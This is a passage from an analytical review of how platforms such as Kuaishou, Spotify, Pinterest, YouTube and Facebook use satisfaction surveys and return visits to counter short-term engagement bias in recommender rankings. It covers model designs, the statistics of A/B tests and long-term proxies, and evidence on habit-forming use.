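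The item's identity was more useful for predicting survey answers than the time spent on it. Information about the person's history and situation alone predicted the answers as well as all the information about the item, and using both worked better still. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from identifying people who are easily pleased.

The live A/B test ran for more than a month against a version that used only the engagement reward. Multiplying the engagement reward by predicted satisfaction reduced engagement with unsatisfying items but did not significantly raise engagement with satisfying ones. A stricter rule worked better. It multiplied the reward by the predicted chance of four or five stars if that chance was above 0.75, and otherwise set the reward to zero. Under this rule, the two ten-minute viewings would earn 9 and 0.

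The stricter rule raised satisfying engagement by 0.23% and cut unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%. The researchers calculated both figures with a separate model that predicts satisfaction for every viewing. They call its scores "ground truth", although these are also predictions. Real survey answers improved too, with five-star answers rising 0.48% and one- and two-star answers falling 1.89%. Likes rose 0.53%, dislikes fell 1.11% and dismissals fell 3.03%. These changes are useful independent evidence because the imputation network did not learn from likes, dislikes or dismissals. The paper does not report retention, so it is unclear whether more people came back.

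The cutoff may cause the recommender to learn mainly from people who are easily pleased. If the model predicts less than 0.75 for nearly everything a hard-to-please person watches, that person's viewing earns almost no reward and the system learns very little from it. The paper does not report results for different groups of people, which would show whether this happened.

Using satisfaction as a reward influences which items the system considers, and it adds no calculation when someone opens the app. But engineers cannot quickly reduce its effect, because changing the cutoff or the satisfaction model requires training the recommender further. Other teams have used return visits as the reward, which has its own difficulties.

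### Training the ranking model on survey answers

Li and colleagues argue that systems that rely on a separately trained satisfaction model are slow to adapt to new survey answers. Their system at Kuaishou, EASQ, trains the ranking model itself on answers as they arrive. Survey answers are scarce, so ordinary training would adjust the model far more often for behaviour, and the answers would have almost no effect. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own path through the network.

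In the lower layers, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that engineers often use to adjust large language models cheaply. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a grid of weights, W₀, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. That is a million weights, far too many to learn from a few answers. LoRA keeps W₀ and adds the product of two thin grids, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), which have only 16,000 weights between them. The layer then has two outputs:

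h = W₀x (from the main weights)

h_LoRA = BAx (from the small added weights)

The network above splits into a behaviour branch and a survey branch, and each uses both outputs:

behaviour branch input = h + fixed(h_LoRA)

survey branch input = fixed(h) + h_LoRA

Here "fixed" means that the branch uses the numbers but sends no gradient back through them. Training on behaviour can therefore adjust only the main weights, and training on survey answers can adjust only the small added ones. The behaviour branch still benefits from the added weights' survey training. Each branch then has its own experts, much like those in YouTube's model.

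Training reduces three errors, or losses, at once. The behaviour loss is high when the behaviour branch ranks a video below one that did worse on behavioural signals. The survey loss is high when the survey branch ranks a satisfying video below an unsatisfying one. The preference loss transfers what the survey branch has learned to the behaviour branch, which alone produces the final ranking.

The preference loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models to favour the responses that people prefer. It compares the model's scores with those of a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy from before the training. A frozen reference would soon be out of date on a video service, so Li and colleagues used the survey branch's current scores instead:

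preference loss = −log σ(β × [log(y⁺/s⁺) − log(y⁻/s⁻)])

Here y is the behaviour branch's score and s is the survey branch's. A plus marks the video people said they were satisfied with, and a minus marks the one they weren't. σ is the same S-shaped function as in Meta's intention-to-return model, and β is 0.1. This loss updates only the behaviour branch.

Suppose the survey branch scores the satisfying video 0.8 and the unsatisfying one 0.4, while the behaviour branch scores both 0.6. The expression in square brackets is −0.69 and the loss is 0.73. If the behaviour branch then learns to score them 0.8 and 0.2, the expression becomes +0.69 and the loss falls to 0.66. With β at 0.1, the pressure to separate the scores further is only about 7% weaker at the end than at the start. Training therefore seems mostly to push the two scores apart, with little influence from the survey branch's reference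 scores.

Li and colleagues removed or replaced the parts one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the LoRA weights caused the largest drop in performance. Replacing the experts with a single network also made the results worse, as did removing the preference loss. They did not test a frozen reference, so the benefit of a moving reference remains unclear.

They also compared EASQ with three other ways of using survey answers, all rebuilt on the same base model. In tests on stored data from two settings in the app, EASQ put a positively rated video first 47.7% of the time in one setting and 51.1% in the other, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best alternative. The live A/B test then ran for seven days in both settings on 5.1% of the main traffic.

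| Change compared with the existing model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day lifetime (retention) | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

Seven-day lifetime usually means the average number of days per week that people open an app. If that average were five, a 0.042% rise would add about two days of use per week for every 1,000 people. The gain in watch time is large by Kuaishou's standards.

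Li and colleagues take the gains as a sign of lasting value to users rather than short-term engagement, but a seven-day test is too short to show that. Engagement and satisfaction rose together, as in Meta's test, so the result provides little evidence about cases where the two conflict. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra network layers rather than the survey answers. A third group, with the same network but randomly shuffled survey answers, would have separated these effects.

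The training also does not correct for differences between people who answer the surveys and people who don't. It needs pairs of videos with different answers, but most people answer too rarely to supply a pair in any short period. Li and colleagues do not explain whether they combine answers from different people. If they do, the model may partly learn who is easily pleased.

Later work at Kuaishou suggests that survey answers did change the ranking. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, measured how well two models' rankings agreed with eight behaviour predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. EASQ agreed less than EMER, an earlier Kuaishou model trained only on behaviour, on seven of the eight. For watch time, EASQ scored 0.598 and EMER 0.667. Yet actual watch time rose in EASQ's live test. The two results come from different tests, but one possible explanation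 is that survey answers corrected errors in the behaviour predictions.

### How engineers set the weights

Each of these systems has parameters that determine how much satisfaction counts. In a ranking formula, the parameter is the weight w. In the reward, it is mainly the 0.75 cutoff, and in EASQ, it is the weights on the survey loss and the preference loss. Li and colleagues found that raising the weight on the preference loss improved results up to a point and then made them worse. The best weight on the survey loss differed between the two settings.

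YouTube's engineers tuned their weights by hand. Shao and colleagues list other methods, including searching a grid of possible weights, reinforcement learning, and the cross-entropy method, which tries random sets of weights and then new ones close to the best. Newer models such as EMER learn how to combine the predictions, but they still need a standard to learn from. They typically count each predicted behaviour equally when determining which of two videos should rank higher, which is itself a choice of weights.

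Shao and colleagues gave more weight to pairs of videos on which these votes conflict, such as when one video is likely to be watched longer and the other to get more likes. Their model estimates its uncertainty about each video, which tends to be high when the predictions disagree. Across three million samples, this uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the mismatch between rankings based on behaviour and rankings based on survey answers. Platforms could use such conflicts to choose which videos to survey people about. In a seven-day A/B test, adding this method to EASQ raised watch time by a further 0.221% and seven-day lifetime by 0.015%, but the researchers do not report survey answers from that test.

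Platforms often want the weights that maximise long-term retention, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, estimating them is a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Experiments can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Testing every combination of three values for each of ten weights would take 59,049 groups of users, and ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms and adjustments.

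The effects are also tiny. Suppose people open an app an average of five days a week, with a standard deviation of two days. By a standard formula, detecting a rise of 0.04%, about what EASQ achieved, requires around 16 million people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier activity can reduce that number, but even a service with 300 million daily users could test very few combinations this way.

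Platforms can instead estimate the weights from past data, which is more precise but introduces bias. For example, people who comment a lot may return more often because they already like the service. A formula that gave comments a large weight for that reason would promote posts that provoke comments without bringing anyone back. As with inverse propensity weighting, statistical adjustments can remove only the differences the platform has recorded.

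Workshop participants reported that active engagement tends to be worth more for retention than passive engagement. They said long comments count for more than short ones, and that following an account or bookmarking an item is a particularly good sign of retention. By that logic, a reply should get more weight than a like, as it does on X. But Epstein and colleagues found that replies had almost no connection with people's stated values, so the best weights for retention may not be the best for what people value.

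Evidence that satisfaction terms help retention is also mixed. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others did not, but the researchers found no clear public evidence on the question.

In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) judge each behaviour by how well it indicates that people value the content, how hard it is for creators to manipulate, and how much error there is in predicting it. In theory, users benefit most when the weights favour behaviours that indicate value well and are easy to predict. In a test on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, weights that took prediction error into account gave users more value than weights that ignored it. They also reduced misinformation, although the researchers had not aimed for that. Survey answers probably indicate value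 well but are hard to predict, so a satisfaction term should get less weight than it would if the answers could be predicted without error.

Prediction errors also affect models that learn their own weights. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DrEM* that such models use predicted behaviour both as an input and as the standard for which of two videos should rank higher. If two videos have predicted like rates of 4.1% and 4.0%, a small error can reverse their order, and the model then trains on the wrong answer. *DrEM* uses past gaps between predicted and actual behaviour to estimate how likely a reversal is for each pair, and corrects more strongly for pairs that are close or noisy.

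### How creators may respond

Creators adjust to whatever the ranking rewards. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis which found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already drawn high engagement. A satisfaction term would also change what creators do, and whether viewers benefit depends partly on how easily creators can fake satisfaction.

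Survey answers themselves are hard to fake because the platform decides whom to ask and about which item, whereas anyone can like or report a post at any time. Workshop participants said that people report and block content strategically to affect what others see. Some platforms limit the influence of these signals or score how trustworthy each user is.

The ranking uses predicted answers, though, and creators can influence the data behind those predictions. If a satisfaction model has learned that likes go with satisfaction, a creator who begs for likes can raise a video's predicted satisfaction without improving the video. Real answers could correct the prediction, but on Kuaishou a video with 50,000 views would typically get fewer than five. Kuaishou's question can also appear early in a video, which creators could exploit by putting the best moment at the start.

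Creators who adapt to the ranking are not always manipulating it. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time gave them a reason to make videos that people would watch rather than just click on, and a satisfaction term that creators know about could similarly encourage videos that people are glad to have watched. In Milli and colleagues' theory, creators also benefit when the weights favour behaviours that indicate value well and are hard to manipulate.

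The live tests of these systems can't measure how creators respond, because they randomly assign viewers and both groups get the same videos. A creator has little reason to change their videos for 5% of the audience, and little time to do so in a week-long test. After a full launch, a satisfaction term could lose value as creators learn to raise the predictions, or gain value as they make better videos. A platform could check by continuing to survey people and comparing their answers with the predictions. If predicted satisfaction kept rising while the answers stayed the same, creators would probably be raising the predictions without making better videos.

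## Using return visits as a long-term target

Platforms get a survey answer for only a tiny share of views, but they can see whether every user comes back. Retention is also what most of them ultimately want. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, call daily active users the core value of a short-video app and say that retention directly affects that number and "reflects user satisfaction". If retention always reflected satisfaction, a platform could train its recommender on return visits alone, without surveys.

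### Two items over many visits

Aiming at retention can change which item a system should prefer. Suppose item A holds people for 10 minutes and 80% of them come back for another visit, while item B holds them for 12 minutes and 75% come back. If every visit goes the same way, the expected total is a shrinking series, where m is the minutes per visit and r is the chance of return:

total minutes = m + rm + r²m + … = m/(1 − r)

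| | Minutes today | Chance of return | Total over repeated visits | Total if each later visit counts 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 80% | 50 | 35.7 |
| Item B | 12 | 75% | 48 | 36.9 |

B produces more minutes today, but A produces slightly more over repeated visits. If B's true chance of return were 76%, the two items would tie at 50 minutes, so an error of one percentage point in estimating that chance can change the decision.

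The last column discounts later visits by γ, as the satisfaction reward in the previous section did. With γ at 0.9, B again scores higher, and A scores higher only if γ is above about 0.95. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) point out in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that two earlier systems used values of 0.4 and 0.9 and applied them at every recommendation. At 0.9, such a system takes into account roughly the next ten recommendations, which on a short-video feed is a few minutes.

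### Why retention is hard to learn from

In the example, one item fills the whole visit. On a real feed, someone may watch 100 videos before leaving, and the platform gets a single outcome for all of them, hours or days later. If watching 100 videos like A instead of 100 like B raises the chance of return by five percentage points, replacing one B video with an A video raises it by about 0.05 points. By a standard formula, an experiment that replaced only one video would need about 11 million people in each group to detect the difference. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health.

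Events outside the app add noise to return visits. In *AURO*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the average chance of returning to a short-video service the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in the next. Active users also return often whatever they see, so a model trained on raw return visits learns mostly about them.

Credit is hard to assign even when the outcome is clear. A person may discover a podcast through a search, hear it again because the home page suggested it, and two months later listen every week. The search result may have been worthwhile only because the home page suggestion followed. Different teams usually run the two pages, each with its own short-term target.

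### Kuaishou's training on time to return

Cai and colleagues built a system for Kuaishou that learns to shorten the time until a person's next visit. Each time someone's app requests more videos, existing models predict eight kinds of behaviour for each candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The new system chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each kind of behaviour, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. The weighted sum is an ordinary ranking formula, but here the weights depend on the person and the moment, which also offers a way to avoid setting them by hand.

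The system uses reinforcement learning to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where each T is the gap between the last request of one visit and the first request of the next. Here γ is 0.95, and it applies once per visit, so requests within the same visit all count fully.

The researchers dealt with noise by dividing each gap between visits by the gap they expected for that person. If a commuter expected back in 1 hour returns after 2 hours, the ratio is 2, which is poor. If an occasional visitor expected back in 8 hours returns after 4 hours, the ratio is 0.5, which is good. The researchers capped the ratio at 3 and trained separate versions of the system for very active and less active people, so that the very active people would not dominate.

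The system learned too slowly from the gaps between visits alone, so the researchers also rewarded it for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares. They justified this by saying that engagement and quick returns are correlated. But a system trained on both can still favour an item that gets a strong immediate reaction.

In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared the system with weights found by the cross-entropy method, one of the search methods described in the previous section. The gains built up slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until about day 100, and the researchers do not explain why. By then people were opening the app 0.45% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was up 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. The test did not include a satisfaction survey.

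These effects are small, but Cai and colleagues say that a 0.01% gain in retention is statistically significant on services of this size. *SWIM* (2026) describes a later Kuaishou test of a new method for choosing among whole lists of videos. The test ran for seven days on 5% of the traffic of a feed with more than 400 million daily users. Time in the app rose by 0.351% (95% interval 0.27% to 0.42%). Seven-day lifetime rose by 0.048% (0.01% to 0.09%), so the true gain could be almost nothing or nearly double the estimate.

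A week may also be too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, a test would show about 15% of it after seven days and about 28% after 14.

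### When a long-term proxy is valid

Companies cannot wait months for every decision, so they look for proxies for long-term outcomes. Medical researchers have the same problem and sometimes judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a heart attack. That works if the drug affects heart attacks only through blood pressure. A drug that lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart would pass the test and harm patients.

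The same condition applies to platforms: the proxy must carry the whole effect of the change on the outcome.

long-term effect = (change in the proxy × effect of the proxy on the outcome) + effect that bypasses the proxy

Suppose a platform sends more notifications, and first-week visits rise by 0.1 per person. In past data, each extra first-week visit was associated with three extra visits over the following three months, so the platform predicts a gain of 0.3 visits per person. But the notifications also annoy people, some of whom mute the app, and this reduces later visits by 0.5 per person. The true effect is a loss of 0.2 visits per person. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

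The number three may also be wrong. People with a lot of free time visit often in the first week and in the following months, so early and later visits are correlated even if one does not cause the other. If an extra early visit causes only one later visit, the prediction would be three times too high even without any annoyance. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, ignoring these shared causes makes estimates from proxies too high.

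A platform can reduce the first problem by training a model, called a surrogate index, to predict the outcome from many proxies. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions that make the standard version valid. Assignment to the test groups must be as good as random, given what the platform knows about people beforehand. The proxies, together with that knowledge, must account for the change's entire effect on the outcome. The relationship between the proxies and the outcome must be the same in the test as in the data used to train the model.

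Optimising a proxy can break the third assumption. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the link no longer holds. A permanent change to a ranking also breaks the second assumption, because the new ranking keeps affecting people after the platform stops measuring the proxies.

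Proxies can still lead to good decisions when the assumptions fail. The simplest proxy is an early measurement of the outcome itself. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data from tests at Netflix to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days. Conclusions based on these predictions matched those from the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% were significant improvements at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. But Netflix would have identified only 65% of the real improvements this way.

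The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so a method that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The early reading showed no effect in about 86.5% of cases, so the two can agree at most 92.5% of the time, and one of the reported figures must be wrong. The 14 days are also part of the 63, which guarantees some agreement.

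Experts at the workshop nevertheless thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. The main exceptions they named were pricing, aggressive monetisation in games, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. Satisfaction models make changes of this last kind. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately gave people worse results, they put more effort into refining their searches, which would look like engagement, but gradually came back less often. Facebook and YouTube have seen similar reversals.

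Evidence about proxies also comes mostly from successful changes, because companies stop tests that look bad and rarely learn how they would have turned out. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that long experiments are the only real check on a proxy. In a 21-month test of advertising on Pandora, a music service, observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Listening habits at Spotify

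Maystre and colleagues predicted whether someone would return to the particular podcast that Spotify had recommended, rather than to Spotify as a whole. This makes it much easier to attribute a return to the recommendation. In one comparison, people who didn't see a recommendation were about a tenth as likely to discover the show as people who did, so nearly all discoveries that followed a recommendation were due to it.

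For a show that someone has never heard, the score is

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of days they return to the show)

The second part, which the researchers call stickiness, covers about 60 days. Suppose a celebrity interview show has a 10% chance of a first listen and an expected two return days, while a daily gardening show has a 6% chance and nine return days. Counting the day of the first listen, the interview show scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the gardening show 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. A system that ranked shows only by the chance of a first listen would choose the interview show.

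The researchers trained the stickiness model on people who had discovered each show anywhere in the app. They assumed that how a person found the show no longer matters after the first listen. This is the proxy condition again, since it means a recommendation affects later listening only through the first listen. They checked this assumption against an experiment, and predicted listening matched actual listening almost perfectly.

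That experiment ran for one week in 12 countries and regions and gave each person one recommendation on the home page. The new and old methods often picked the same show, so the researchers looked at the 63% of people for whom the two picks differed. People who got the new recommendations were less likely to try the show, but over the next 60 days they as a group spent 81% more minutes on it and listened to it on 32% more days.

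A second test ran for nine weeks on a row of suggestions near the top of the home page. In the eighth week, people in the test group spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts across the whole app. The share who had made a lasting discovery, meaning a new show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours, rose by 5.4%. The gain in listening took many weeks to appear in full. The reported measures cover only podcasts, so some of the extra minutes may have replaced music, and the researchers do not report whether more people kept using Spotify.

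The method has a weakness with new shows, because the system can't count how many people return over 60 days until the 60 days have passed. Until then, it gave every new show the same stickiness. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) therefore updated the prediction as each day's listening came in. Their model first learns from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. If listeners to a ten-day-old show return more often than listeners to past shows did at that stage, the model raises the show's predicted stickiness. It also tracks how uncertain the prediction is.

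The early data must cover more than one point in time. In a simulation with 200 shows, a version that used only whether people returned the day after discovering a show performed badly and, unlike the other versions, did not improve much with experience. Without knowledge from older shows, the new method did no better than waiting 60 days.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users, comparing the new method with the earlier stickiness model. For recently released shows, the new method increased 60-day listening minutes per recommendation seen by more than 50% and discoveries by nearly 30%. Across all shows, it increased minutes by more than 10% but slightly reduced discoveries. Both groups saw about the same number of recommendations, so the gain came from better matching of shows to users.

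### Saves and shallow clicks at Pinterest

Pinterest users save images, called Pins, to their own boards. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) used returns to saved Pins as a proxy for retention. They extended Pinterest's ranking formula with the predicted chance that someone would save a Pin and then either see it again on their own board the same day or tap on it within a week. They gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight for a save.

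Pinterest tested the formula for two months in 2025 with about 24 million people. Taps on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18%, total time in the app by 0.39% and the number of active users by 0.1%. The test supports the proxy better than the company's earlier analysis, which found that people who went back to a saved Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. Jiang and colleagues warn that that finding does not show that revisiting makes people active, because active people may revisit sooner.

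Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at this kind of confusion in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked for behaviour on a single day that predicted this change, and measured each behaviour in two ways. The first compared its amount with the person's own past amounts. The second divided the amount by the number of Pins the person saw that day and compared the result with their usual rate.

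| Behaviour on the day | Link with later use, by amount | Link with later use, by rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Touching many topics lightly | Positive | Negative |
| Starting from a wide variety of Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Using several parts of the app | Positive | Negative |
| Following chains of related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Saving Pins | Positive | Positive |
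| Exploring several topics in depth | Positive | Positive |

An invented example shows how the sign can change. If someone who normally clicks on two of 20 Pins clicks on five of 100 one day, their clicks more than double but their click rate falls from 10% to 5%. The lower rate suggests skimming, even though the number of clicks suggests an unusually engaged day. Four of the seven behaviours in the table, including clicks, which many ranking formulas reward, switch from good signs to bad ones when measured by rate instead of amount. These are correlations, and the model behind them was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70.

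Wang and colleagues turned the stronger signals into training targets. When they rewarded Pins that led to further saves, downloads or screenshots later in the visit, weekly active users rose by 0.1%. They also penalised Pins that people enlarged and left within a second without doing anything else. This penalty improved the overall figures, but over a longer period it reduced retention among less active people, for whom half a second was a better cutoff. With separate cutoffs for more and less active people, a month-long test showed 0.35% more time in the app, positive trends in active users for both groups, and fewer people hiding or reporting Pins.

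The researchers also argue that deeper activity leads to longer sessions, and that longer sessions lead to quicker returns. As evidence for the second step, they report that people come back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Jiang and colleagues' warning also applies here. In the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a session can be longer because its items make it harder to stop.

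### An inconclusive test on a job service

Return visits can also help a system focus on the people most likely to leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) studies Wantedly Visit, a Japanese service that recommends candidates to recruiters. Candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to stop using it, while further matches made little difference to those who already had several. The old system ranked candidates by their chance of a match, so it gave most of the exposure to people who needed it least. The researchers raised the scores of reasonably suitable candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters.

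They randomly assigned about 3,000 recruiters to each system for four weeks in November and December 2025, and counted a candidate as lost if they did not log in during those weeks. About 20,000 candidates were seen by recruiters using the new system, and their odds of leaving were 0.957 times those of candidates seen by the other recruiters. If 20% would otherwise have left, about 19.3% would leave under the new system. The p-value was 0.128, so a difference at least this large would come up about one time in eight if the change had no effect. Many candidates also appeared to recruiters in both groups, which would make any real difference harder to detect. An analysis without those candidates gave a similar but even less certain estimate (0.948).

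The test neither confirms nor rules out a benefit. It also doesn't show why people with few matches leave. Some may be disappointed. Others may have written a thin profile because they were only half looking for a job, and received few messages as a result.

### Whether return visits measure value

Platforms can reasonably argue for using retention because people who dislike a service can leave, and many do. The pattern at Wantedly fits this. The Bing experiment is stronger evidence because Microsoft deliberately made the search results worse and then saw people drift away. Leaving also means giving something up, if only a habit or a convenience, so it is harder to dismiss as careless than a tap on a survey.

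The two-selves model partly supports the argument. In the example given earlier, the person kept coming back until the net value of a visit would have dropped below zero. One person's return visit therefore shows that the service is worth something to them, but not how much. Across millions of people with different alternatives, a few would stop returning each time the value of a visit fell, so retention would drop slightly long before most people left. A platform would need a long and very large test to detect that drop.

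The model also assumes that people judge correctly what a visit will be worth. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this with a randomised experiment. They paid some people to cut down on social media temporarily, and those people still used it less after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is habit-forming, since one day's use makes the next day's more likely. People who were given the option to limit their own future screen time also used their phones substantially less. People without self-control problems would have little reason to set such limits. Other evidence suggested that people gave little thought to how habits form and were only partly aware of their lack of self-control.

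From these results, the three economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Allcott and colleagues put the share at about a third in a 2026 policy brief, where they describe the experiment as covering six platforms and roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020. The estimate depends on their economic model and concerns time spent, not the number of visits. But if lapses of self-control account for a third of the time, they probably account for some of the visits too.

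Social pressure can also bring people back. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with real stakes on college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Economists usually value a service by asking how much money someone would need to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that standard, both platforms made students better off. But being the only one without TikTok is unpleasant because the platform is popular. Once the researchers accounted for this, the estimated benefit became negative.

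For example, a student might want $40 to quit Instagram while everyone else stays, but be willing to pay $10 for everyone, including them, to quit together. This student opens Instagram every day and has perfect retention, yet would prefer that it did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that many users are in this position and feel compelled to use social media. The studies cover students and two platforms, so the share could be quite different among older people or on a service like YouTube, where missing out matters less.

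Despite both results, retention can still be useful for comparing two rankings. In an A/B test, both groups start with the same habits and the same friends on the service, so their effects largely cancel out. They matter when the change being tested strengthens habits or social pressure, for example by sending more notifications or by showing people more posts that their friends will expect them to have seen. Retention would then rise for reasons that have little to do with how good the posts are. Retention can also fall because a service works well, as when a job service quickly finds someone a good job and they stop using it.

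A survey of both groups could separate these cases, but its questions could not be ones chosen because they predict return visits, since those may pick up the same habits. None of the tests on return visits at Kuaishou, Spotify and Pinterest described here reports whether satisfaction differed between the two groups. The closest evidence is the drop in hidden and reported Pins at Pinterest, which shows that people objected to less of what they saw.

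## Testing whether short-term engagement bias has fallen

Platforms add predicted satisfaction to a ranking, or optimize it for return visits, partly to reduce short-term engagement bias. Most of their live tests measured watch time, likes and visits, all of which can rise without the bias falling. Companies have published little of the other evidence needed to test whether the bias has fallen.

### What would count as evidence

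The most direct evidence would be survey answers that people give after the ranking changes. Engineers need real answers from both the changed group and the comparison group, because a satisfaction model's predictions will nearly always rise once the ranking selects for them. The comparison is more convincing if it includes a question the model never trained on. A model trained on "Are you satisfied with this video?" might learn to favour clips that get a quick, cheerful tap, which would improve answers to that question even if people thought no better of the time they had spent. Asking both groups whether the videos were worth their time would help to catch this.

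The improvement also has to last, because people often explore a feed that has changed and then lose interest.

The new ranking should also give up some immediate engagement where engagement and satisfaction favour different videos. Overall figures can't show whether it does. Suppose the two measures favour the same video for 90% of views and different videos for the other 10%. Two companies each report that watch time rose by 0.5% and the share of satisfied answers rose by one percentage point. The table gives invented figures that could produce these results.

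| | Watch time | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, where the two agree | +0.5% | +1.2 points |
| Company A, where they conflict | +0.5% | −0.8 points |
| Company B, where the two agree | +1.0% | +0.5 points |
| Company B, where they conflict | −4.0% | +5.5 points |

Total engagement can rise whether short-term engagement bias has grown or fallen. Company A has become better at matching people with videos, but its bias has grown slightly, since its viewers now watch more and enjoy it less where engagement and satisfaction conflict. Company B has reduced its bias, and better matching elsewhere has more than made up for the lost watch time.

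### Tests long enough to show a reversal

YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos is the best-known case of a platform accepting an early loss. Cristos Goodrow has given two accounts of it. In the one that Cunningham and colleagues cite, from John Doerr's book, a 0.5% loss in watch time at three weeks had become a gain by three months. In *On YouTube’s recommendation system*, Goodrow writes that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos, and he doesn't mention an early loss. Both accounts end with a gain. If they describe the same test and the second figure was measured at its end, the effect on watch time rose by about one percentage point in around two months.

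Neither account explains the recovery. Viewers may have come back more often because they were getting better videos, which would mean they valued the change. The recovery may instead have been a technical adjustment, because YouTube's models learn from behaviour and may have needed a few weeks to find other videos that the same people would watch for as long. Survey answers from both groups would have helped to separate these explanations.

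Facebook ran the opposite experiment for much longer. It gave a random group of users, which it called the "minimal integrity holdout", a ranking with fewer quality terms. Quality terms are scores that a platform assigns to an item regardless of who sees it, such as how much a headline resembles clickbait. Removing the terms for clickbait and for "adsfarm" content (presumably pages made mainly to carry advertisements) had the biggest effect. After one month, people in the group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users.

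Cunningham and colleagues took the one-month result from a 2019 internal document. This is probably "Deep Dive On Minimal Integrity Holdout", a file in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, the index of leaked Facebook files that Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues compiled for Gizmodo. The two-year result comes from *Broken Code* (2023), a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues do not give its size. If Facebook kept its later quality terms from the same group, the group was missing more of them after two years than after one month, so the two results may not measure the same thing.

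Both early effects were only around half a percent, but effects that small can decide whether a company launches a change. According to the publisher's summary of Horwitz's book, fixing Facebook often meant losing tenths of a percent of user engagement, which the company's leaders were unwilling to accept. A manager who saw only the one-month figures would have concluded that the quality terms were reducing activity on Facebook.

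Early results don't always reverse. Facebook and Instagram have also tested roughly chronological feeds, and people's use of the services fell early and stayed down.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% at three weeks | Above the comparison group at three months |
| Facebook removes quality terms | Items seen up about 0.4% at one month | Activity lower at two years |
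| Facebook orders the feed roughly by time (2018) | Time spent down 3% at ten days | Still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook and Instagram do the same (2020) | Not given | Time spent down 20% and 10% on average over three months |

In the chronological tests, a short experiment would have found the right direction of the effect but probably greatly underestimated its size. In the two tests that changed the quality of what people saw, it would have found the wrong direction. This fits the workshop report by Sigerson and colleagues, in which experts named changes to content quality among the main exceptions to the rule that effects keep the same sign over time.

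Neither reversal involved a satisfaction survey. YouTube and Facebook were changing how they treated clickbait and tabloid material, which their own staff or models had identified. The tests show that early engagement can be a poor guide to later engagement, and that a two-week test can be too short to reveal this. They only indirectly support the idea that predictions based on surveys would identify the same videos.

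### What Facebook learned from its surveys

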